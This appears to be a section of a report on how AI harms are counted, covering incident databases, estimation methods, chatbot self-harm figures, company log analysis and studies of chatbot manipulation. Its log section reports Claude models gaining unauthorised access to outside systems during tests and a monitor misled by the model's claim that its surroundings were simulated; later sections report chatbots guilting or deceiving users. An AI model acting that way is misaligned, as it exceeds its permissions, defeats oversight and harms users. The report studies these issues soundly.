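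Neither study shows that a company broke the law. A misleading image in Google's search results may matter a lot to the person it depicts but hardly matter to someone deciding whether to buy shares in Alphabet. Filings also omit private companies. Of the 9,001 pooled incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the US regulator, and OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

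Both studies started from incidents already in the databases, so they show how little of the public record reaches company filings but can't show how much the databases miss. To find that out, a study would have to start from incidents disclosed elsewhere and check how many the databases contain. Company filings would be a poor source for this, because they disclose so few incidents, and mostly ones large enough to have made the news anyway.

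### Estimating the total from two lists

That opposite search is the basis of capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish and epidemiologists use to count patients missing from disease registers. Suppose two organisations each compile a list of people in one country who lost money to voice-cloning fraud last year. One list has 300 names, the other has 400, and 120 names appear on both.

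The second list can serve as a test of the first. The first list contains 120 of the second list's 400 names, which is 30%. If it also found 30% of all victims, then its 300 names are 30% of the total, and the total is about 1,000. With lists of n1 and n2 cases and m cases in common:

total ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m = 300 × 400 ÷ 120 = 1,000

Between them the lists hold 580 different people, so about 420 victims are on neither.

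The method can fail at the step from "30% of the second list" to "30% of everyone", which assumes that being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. That assumption is false when both lists come from the same newspapers.

Suppose that fraudsters actually robbed 5,000 people, that newspapers wrote about 1,000 of the victims, and that both organisations worked only from newspapers. If each picked its cases independently from those 1,000, the lists would still share about 120 names and the formula would still give 1,000, which is the number of victims in the newspapers. The other 4,000 could not appear on either list, and no one could detect them from the overlap. If both organisations also preferred famous cases, the overlap might grow to 200, and the estimate would drop to 600.

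Some errors instead make the estimate too high. If the lists describe the same people differently and a researcher overlooks 40 of the 120 matches, the estimate rises to 1,500. Lists that specialise, for instance in different languages, overlap too little, which also inflates the estimate.

The newspaper problem is severe in the AI incident databases. To find duplicates among the three collections, Allmendinger and colleagues began by joining records that shared an AIID number or the web address of a news article. This method works because the collections use the same articles. Applying the formula to their overlap would therefore at best estimate how many AI incidents the press has covered.

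For narrow topics, the numbers are also too small. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues had only six individuals from the AIID and three cases from the OECD's monitor. The formula would give a total of nine if two cases appeared in both sources, eighteen if one did, and no answer if none did.

A useful second list would have to be compiled without relying on the press. Calls to a fraud helpline or notes from hospital emergency departments might work, if staff asked about AI and recorded the answer. With three or more lists, statisticians can partly correct for dependence between them. But adding lists can't reveal people who would never appear on any of them, such as loan applicants who don't know that a model rejected them.

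### Scaling up from complaints

Surveys can reach victims who never reported anything. If a survey shows what share of victims complain, dividing the number of complaints by that share gives an estimate of the number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues take this share from research at the US Federal Trade Commission, based on surveys between 2005 and 2017. About 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, 1,000 complaints would imply roughly 20,800 victims (1,000 ÷ 0.048), or about 21 per complaint.

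Mengesha and colleagues round the multiplier to 20 and try it on investment scams, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The result depends heavily on the share of victims who complain. If 3% complain, 1,000 complaints imply about 33,000 victims, and if 10% do, they imply 10,000. The surveys also predate cheap voice cloning and cover frauds of every kind. And the 4.8% includes complaints to many bodies, so the share of victims who complain to any one of them must be smaller, and the right multiplier for that body's complaints must be larger.

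A multiplier that estimates the number of victims can't safely be applied to their losses, because those who lose the most are more likely to complain. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 victims, 400 lost $20,000 each and 9,600 lost $200 each. If 300 of the first group and 200 of the second complain, the complaint rate is 5%, and multiplying the 500 complaints by 20 correctly gives 10,000 victims. But the complaints report $6.04 million in losses, and multiplying that by 20 gives about $121 million, when the victims lost less than $10 million.

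Scaling up the recorded count also doesn't show whether AI was involved. A victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI in the complaint, and someone who still believes in a fake investment adviser won't report any fraud in a survey. The multiplier must come from a survey of the same harm, because the rate at which consumers report fraud can't be used to estimate how often people report a chatbot that encouraged them to hurt themselves.

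### Asking for a direction instead of a total

Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded cases as a minimum, look for other sources, and ask whether a harm is growing or shrinking relative to use, rather than trying to correct the databases with either method. Their framework starts by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. The question then takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

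For chatbots and self-harm, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a bad reply, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Writing these definitions down prevents an analyst from counting deaths one year and bad replies the next.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

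1. An authoritative source gives the number directly.
2. No single source is enough, so the analyst combines partial ones.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, and the analyst declines to estimate.

We can be only as confident in a combined figure as in the weaker of its two estimates. Self-driving cars are an example of good evidence, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 of these in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage. They estimate that the cars' mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million between those years. Crashes almost doubled, while crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. But only the crash count belongs in the first tier, because Mengesha and colleagues had to piece the mileage together from an industry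 association's totals and milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo had publicised.

Comparing the two trends puts each question into one of four categories.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure grows | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure shrinks | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish one of the trends, the framework calls the question "unclassifiable", as it does for its cases on cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams. The labels describe direction only, so "mitigating" can be misleadingly reassuring. It applies to self-driving cars in a year when their crashes nearly doubled.

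### The self-harm estimate, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues used second-tier evidence to estimate that chatbots had 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for users who show signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's grades for ChatGPT's replies. For the first and last months, these steps give roughly the following results.

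| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Relevant conversations in the month | 220,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 8% |
| Bad conversations in the month | 130,000 | 130,000 |

Over the full years, exposure tripled from about 4 million conversations to 12 million, while the harm rate nearly halved, from 0.6 to 0.33. The category is therefore classed as "mitigating", although the number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds.

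The yearly totals don't show how steeply bad conversations fell in late 2025. The assumed share of bad replies drops from 60% to 20% in August and to 8% in October, so bad conversations peaked in July. By December there were about as many as in January 2024, with seven times as many users. Someone who saw only the yearly total rise from 2.4 to 4 million would probably expect 2026 to have begun worse than 2025, but the same arithmetic suggests it began better. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

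The gap in reporting is surely large, but it can't be measured by comparing these millions with the AIID's two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025, because the two sources count different things. Most of the AIID's individual cases concern a person who died or was hurt, while the estimate counts inadequate replies, many of which may have injured nobody.

From 2024 to 2025, AIID matches rose sixfold, or threefold if only individual people count, while the estimated harm rose 1.7-fold. This suggests that a bad conversation was more likely to enter the public record in 2025, perhaps because lawsuits had made the subject newsworthy. If so, the assumption that reporting propensity holds steady fails here. But the counts are tiny, and the framework's rule for database searches is to infer no trend when either year has fewer than three matches.

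### How far to trust the millions

The 60% figure probably deserves the most suspicion. It comes from conversations that OpenAI describes as "challenging", but Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every conversation in which a user seeks help. A model that fails most of the hard cases may handle the ordinary ones well. If the share of bad replies in everyday use were 6%, the total for 2024 would be 240,000 instead of 2.4 million. Other errors lower the estimate. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the question also includes people with vaguer suicidal thoughts. Older models also tended to get worse over long conversations, which a test on short ones could miss.

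The 0.15% doesn't affect the harm rate, because it multiplies both the bad conversations and all the relevant ones and so cancels out. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes only from OpenAI's grades, while user numbers determine how much weight each month gets. The grades don't cover models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is a guess extrapolated from later models.

The estimate also applies one company's figures to every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so any error from this assumption grew. Suppose that other companies' chatbots handled a third of the 12 million conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all. Then 2.4 million of their 4 million conversations would be bad, as would about 2.7 million of ChatGPT's 8 million. The total would be 5.1 million instead of 4 million, and the rate would be 42%, still well below 60%.

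Users of other chatbots may also raise the subject more often. Character.AI, the largest platform for talking to invented characters, had 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers, and such platforms tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. If people on rival chatbots sought such help three times as often as ChatGPT's users, and those chatbots had not improved, the total for 2025 would approach 10 million, with a rate of about 49%. The total more than doubles in these tests, but the direction holds up fairly well as long as OpenAI's grades are roughly right and its rivals were not much better than ChatGPT in 2024.

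Mengesha and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this, although it gives "mitigating" a weight of only 59%. They draw many random values for the four estimates and check which way the rate moves. By their formula, it falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of the draws and rises by that much in 14%, so on their assumptions the chance that the rate fell is above 80%. The weight is lower because a final step subtracts the second share from the first, divides the result (about 69%) between "mitigating" and "escalating", and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". However, the error factors are rough guesses, and the factor of two that they allowed for harm would not cover the tenfold error that the "challenging" conversations could have introduced.

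The companies hold the missing numbers, so better guesses about error won't help much. Google's Gemini is the second most used chatbot, and as of May 2026 Google had not published the share of its users who have such conversations. That figure, together with grades for Gemini's replies in an ordinary sample of those conversations, would replace the largest part of what Mengesha and colleagues had to take from OpenAI.

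## What can AI companies see in their own logs?

A chatbot company can store every message its users send, every reply they get, and the account involved. These logs cover private harms that no reporter hears about, so they could fill in much of what the public databases miss. But a company has to search its logs before it can count anything, and each way of searching gives it a different unit to count. A classifier flags messages or conversations, a ban closes an account, and a threat report describes an operation that may involve many accounts.

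### What sets off a flag

AI companies search their logs mostly with automatic tools. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, and staff may review what these tools find. A classifier usually gives each message a score, and the company picks the score that triggers a flag. Lowering that threshold catches more real violations but also flags more messages that break no rules, so the number of flags can rise even if people's behavior doesn't change.

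The number also depends on what the flags are for. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a classifier that displays a banner with crisis helplines when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. Anthropic designed it to respond to fiction on those subjects as well as to users who may be at risk. This is reasonable for a banner, because showing a helpline to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but a count of banners would include users who were only writing fiction.

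Hash matching is more exact but much narrower. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The company compares the hash of each image a user uploads with a list of hashes from known images of child sexual abuse. A match is strong evidence, but hash matching can't detect images that aren't on the list, so companies also use classifiers to look for new material. Hash matches made up 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. These matches were to known images that people uploaded, so they are little help in estimating how many new images AI has produced.

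Companies also accept reports from users. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's reporting form from an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Users who get no reply have little reason to send another report, though someone may still have read the first. Staff also have trouble keeping up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't get through the millions of ChatGPT messages it was given.

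These tools find only the harms that the company has thought to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation when disturbing conversations began to spread. The company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not realise how many such conversations there were.

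### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the figure it had published for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
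| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The 11.4 million figure counts banned accounts, not people who misused Claude, and one person with the right software can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on supported regions. The total therefore counts a fraudster the same as a student who signed up from a country where Claude isn't available, and Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown. The rise could reflect more misuse, more automated sign-ups, better detection or stricter enforcement of the regional rules.

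The reversals give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. If Anthropic reversed only mistaken bans, at least 42,000 were mistaken. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million (10.6% of 11.4 million). That is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, though some of them will have switched to another chatbot instead. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled in six months. Either Anthropic's enforcement became less accurate as it expanded, or its reviewers became more lenient.

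There is no comparable total for OpenAI. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives child-safety reports and government requests for the same six months, but no bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes moderation figures for the European Union, as the Digital Services Act requires, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how it counts them. Hiding a piece of content and closing the account behind it counts as two actions. Warnings are listed as suspensions, so the suspension total includes users who never lost access. OpenAI cautions that the figures may not be comparable with those of other services or with its own from other years.

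### How Clio summarises conversations

A list of flags can only contain what somebody decided to flag. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody had specified in advance, without having staff read users' conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
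2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers have similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
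6. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to specific tasks, for analysts to browse.

If several hundred people ask Claude to explain their dreams, an analyst sees a cluster about dream interpretation and its size, but can't read the dreams. In a sample of one million conversations, more than 10% were about developing websites and mobile apps. Grouping conversations this way costs only about $49 per 100,000.

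To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics and had it sort them. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure common topics, but much weaker evidence that it can measure harm. Artificial chats on ordinary topics contain no users trying to hide their purpose, and with a 6% error rate, mistakes would far outnumber real cases of anything that happens once in a thousand conversations.

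When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to the accounts in it. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule on its own, but together they revealed a coordinated spam network, which Anthropic banned. Tamkin and colleagues also looked for unexpected risks in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules forbid this, so it would add to any count of election-related violations, but few people would call it an AI harm.

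Clio can also help check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations.

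These comparisons treat the model's ratings as correct, so they won't reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio won't find a single case of extreme misuse, because one case doesn't form a cluster, and that finding no misuse doesn't prove there was none.

### What investigators' threat reports add

Threat reports are case studies. Investigators identify a group of accounts that appear to belong to the same people, read what the users asked the model to do, and look for the results elsewhere on the internet.

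A case from August 2026 shows why the last step is important. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation. A cluster of ChatGPT accounts from Russia had been promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work under the wrong names and a "sovereignty" index that made Russia look good. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences.

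A classifier that reads only chats could not have found the website or estimated its audience. OpenAI also separates what the operators did with AI from what they did without it. This helps in attributing harm to AI, because tasks such as copying an academic paper don't require a chatbot.

But threat reports can't be added up into a total. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI's February 2026 report covered romance scammers, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. One case may involve three accounts and another three hundred. The number of cases also depends on how many investigators the company employs, which leads they follow and what the company chooses to publish, so twice as many reports in a year may only mean that the company hired more investigators. A threat report is still good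 evidence that a kind of misuse exists, and it shows in some detail how that misuse works.

### Users in distress

The best-known figures from any company's logs are about mental health. OpenAI published them on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
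| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society put these shares at 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, which implies 800 million weekly users. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. The columns also don't match exactly, because the user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

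We can't convert a weekly share into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people return. With 1.2 million users showing these signs each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are always the same people, to about 62 million, if they are different people every week. OpenAI could work out the actual number from its account records.

These shares count users in distress, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI also estimated that its newest model gave unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm 65% less often than the August 2025 version, but it published only this relative reduction, not the rates themselves. A drop from 60% to 21% would be a 65% reduction, and so would a drop from 6% to about 2%. Mengesha and colleagues needed the starting rate in ordinary use for their estimate but did not have it.

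The 0.15% share of users in distress dates from October 2025, and two later OpenAI posts on the same work did not update it. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users. At the old rate, that would be about 1.35 million people in distress a week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported better test scores. Anthropic's description of its own classifier for suicide and self-harm doesn't include a share of users.

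### Why rare events are so hard to count

OpenAI warned that its figures "may change materially", and that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly affect the results. Anyone who counts a rare harm with a classifier faces the same arithmetic problem.

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged conversations would be harmful.

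| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 994,005 | 994,105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.59% of conversations, nearly six times the true share of 0.1%. Only 900 of the 5,895 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The classifier rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are so many harmless conversations that false flags outnumber correct ones by more than five to one. OpenAI compares this to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

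If the company knows its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for this. The flagged share is made up of real cases that the classifier caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

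In the example, this gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 ÷ 0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

The answer depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. Suppose the company sees the same 5,895 flags but isn't sure how often the classifier flags harmless conversations.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.54% |
| 99.6% | 0.21% |
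| 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 99.45% | 0.04% |
| 99.4% | Below zero, so effectively 0% |

If the company assumed a specificity of 99.4%, it would expect about 6,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, more than its total number of flags. Under the formula, false alarms would then account for every flag, although there are 1,000 real cases. A mistake about sensitivity distorts the estimate far less. Assuming 45% instead of 90% would only double it.

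Measuring the classifier's specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would require checking it on roughly 76,000 conversations known to be harmless, and the estimated prevalence could still be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%.

Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If staff read 1,000 of the 5,895, they would find about 153 real cases. The company could then multiply the share of conversations flagged by the share of flags that are right, and divide by the sensitivity (0.59% × 15.3% ÷ 90% = 0.1%). With sampling error, the estimate would fall between about 0.09% and 0.12%, as long as the sensitivity is right. But the sensitivity is hard to check because the 100 missed cases are scattered among 994,105 unflagged conversations, and staff would have to read about 10,000 private conversations, nearly all of them innocent, to find one.

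Readers also disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether its models' replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When a harm is that rare and experts disagree that often, it isn't clear what standard a count could be checked against.

OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of the tools behind its 0.15% figure, or say whether it had corrected for false alarms. If 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users whom the tools flagged, the true share could be well below or well above it. If 30% of the flags were right and the tools caught 90% of real cases, the true share would be 0.05%, or 400,000 of 800 million users. If 90% of the flags were right but the tools caught only half of real cases, it would be 0.27%, or about 2.2 million users.

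To arrive at 0.15%, OpenAI's tools must be far more specific than the classifier in the example, or must check each case more than once. At a specificity of 99.5% per conversation, a person who has 20 harmless conversations in a week would have a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and ChatGPT would appear to have tens of millions of suicidal users. The same caution applies to other studies that use a model to sort conversations, including one that looked for harmful influence on users in 1.5 million Claude conversations.

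### The count depends on the search

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for harm done by its models. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, each a record of what a model did during a test, and announced on July 30 that it had found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

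It then ran a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with security tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious.

All four incidents were in the records before July 30, and the count rose from three to four because Anthropic searched more of those records. The apparent rate fell from one in 47,000 transcripts (three in 141,000) to one in 120 million (four in 481 million). Neither rate measures how often Claude does this when it has the chance. That would require counting only tests in which the model could reach the internet, and most of the 481 million transcripts were probably not from such tests. Anthropic could equally have counted seven runs instead of four incidents, because one incident consisted of four separate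 runs against the same target.

The large search found all four known incidents again, but this is only slightly reassuring. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Anthropic also designed the search knowing what those four looked like, so other kinds of incident might be harder to find.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can make mistakes too. Anthropic tested whether some of its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one that concerned Anthropic most, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated the episode as harmless. This problem differs from poor specificity in a classifier because the model's own explanation can mislead the monitor, which makes errors most likely in the cases the company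 most wants to count.

### What logs cannot show

Chat logs don't show what users do after a conversation ends. Anthropic used Clio to study conversations in which people sought emotional support, and found that users typically sounded more positive as the conversation went on. It took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative feelings. That may be right, but a user who cheers up during a conversation can still act on bad advice the next morning, and one who leaves upset may then call a doctor. To find out what happened, researchers would have to contact users afterwards or link the logs to other records, such as hospital data, and both raise serious privacy problems.

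Logs also give only a partial view of misuse. If a user asks for a polite email from a law firm, the log contains the email but doesn't show whether the firm exists, whether the user sent the message or whether anybody paid. The scammers in OpenAI's February report used social media accounts alongside ChatGPT, so the conversations with their victims could be on another company's servers. Even within one service, some risks become visible only across several conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026. In rare, high-risk cases, it now keeps short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs, but these aren't available to other companies' chatbots.

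Some AI use never reaches a company's logs. The developers of open-weight models publish the files that make the models work, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run them privately. The developer can't see the messages, flag misuse or ban the user. This private use makes trends in other companies' logs harder to interpret. If Anthropic or OpenAI bans a gang of fraudsters and the gang moves to an open-weight model, recorded misuse goes down while the fraud continues.

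Companies also leave out some of their own traffic. The published Clio results cover people who use Claude's website on free and individual paid plans, and exclude business customers and software that other companies have built on Claude. Even Anthropic's safety searches leave out certain trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. These exclusions may be right for privacy, but an automated system that screens job applicants or answers a bank's customers would generate this kind of business traffic.

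A company may also fail to record traffic it meant to monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not block anything on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also stopped flags from being recorded, so the company's monitoring showed no problem there for eleven months.

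Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had a model review them, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors tested the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, although its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations the model missed. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about.

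## How often do chatbots mislead or manipulate the people who use them?

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness instead of giving them reasons. If a chatbot tells a woman that her pension fund charges high fees and shows her the figures, she can check them and make up her own mind. If it tells her that her friends will laugh at her for staying in the fund, or that a better offer ends tonight when it doesn't, it is manipulating her, even if leaving is a good idea.

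Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing someone's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Under one influential theory, influence must be hidden to count as manipulation. That includes a false deadline but excludes a guilt trip, because the target usually notices it, even though most people would still call it manipulative. A definition that includes exploiting a weakness covers both.

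A chatbot can also mislead people without manipulating them, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### Why manipulation is hard to count

People often don't notice manipulation, so asking them about it is not a reliable way to measure it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that people may misunderstand how an AI system works, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour can itself prompt them to say yes.

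Intent is another difficulty. We judge a human fraudster partly by what he was trying to do, but there is no agreed way to establish what a chatbot is trying to do. If a company trains a model to keep people chatting, the model may learn to make them feel guilty about leaving, even if no engineer wanted that. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could look instead at what the designers intended, or at the harm they should have foreseen. That may help a court decide who is responsible, but researchers would still need a way to decide which transcripts to count as manipulation.

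Transcripts also don't show a chatbot's effect on the user. If a user thanks the chatbot and says she will leave her husband tonight, we can't tell from the log whether she would have left anyway, or whether she was right to. Carroll and colleagues note that measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and people often change their minds without AI.

Researchers therefore count things that are easier to observe, such as manipulative phrases in a test, risky patterns in real conversations, or patients whose doctors mention a chatbot.

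### What models do in tests

The cheapest tests involve no people. *CogManip* (2026) examines 13 models by having one copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play the human user while another judges the conversation. This makes it easy to compare models, but it can't show whether a real person would have believed what they said.

Google DeepMind ran a much more realistic test of its model Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and asked for their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some participants then chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by donating part of their bonus payment.

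In every chat, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told one version to use manipulative techniques and told the other not to deceive anyone. They then used a language model to check the policy chats for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version told not to deceive.

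These are shares of replies, so the share of conversations with at least one affected reply is higher. If the techniques appeared at random, someone who received five replies would have a 37% chance of encountering at least one at the lower rate (1 − 0.912⁵) and an 84% chance at the higher rate.

More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of Gemini influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing opinions, but not at reversing them. On supplements, the version given only a goal strengthened existing opinions less often than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, and disparaging other people with more.

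The 8.8% figure doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people in everyday use, because the study had no version that answered questions without a hidden goal. But it suggests that a business that gives a chatbot a sales target may get some manipulation it didn't ask for. The changes of opinion don't measure manipulation alone, because Gemini also gave honest arguments, and a conversation may hold people's attention better than a set of cards.

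Akbulut and colleagues also generated some chats with simulated participants, and found manipulative techniques more often in those than in the chats with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about any rate measured with simulated users.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

AI companion apps offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. 200 times per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app and then say goodbye. Two people read the replies.

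| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, 37.4% of replies from the first five apps were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you"), while others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app evidently doesn't have to manipulate its users.

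The study's abstract describes these as "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. The 37.4% is a share of replies to goodbyes, not of conversations, and it gives each app equal weight regardless of how many people use it. In logs from Flourish, Cleverbot (an older chatbot) and a research chatbot, users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often, about 4% to 9% of their conversations contain a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

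The figure also depends on what the readers counted as manipulative. About a third of the replies they counted suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say innocently. Without that category, at least 24.6% of replies would still count as manipulative.

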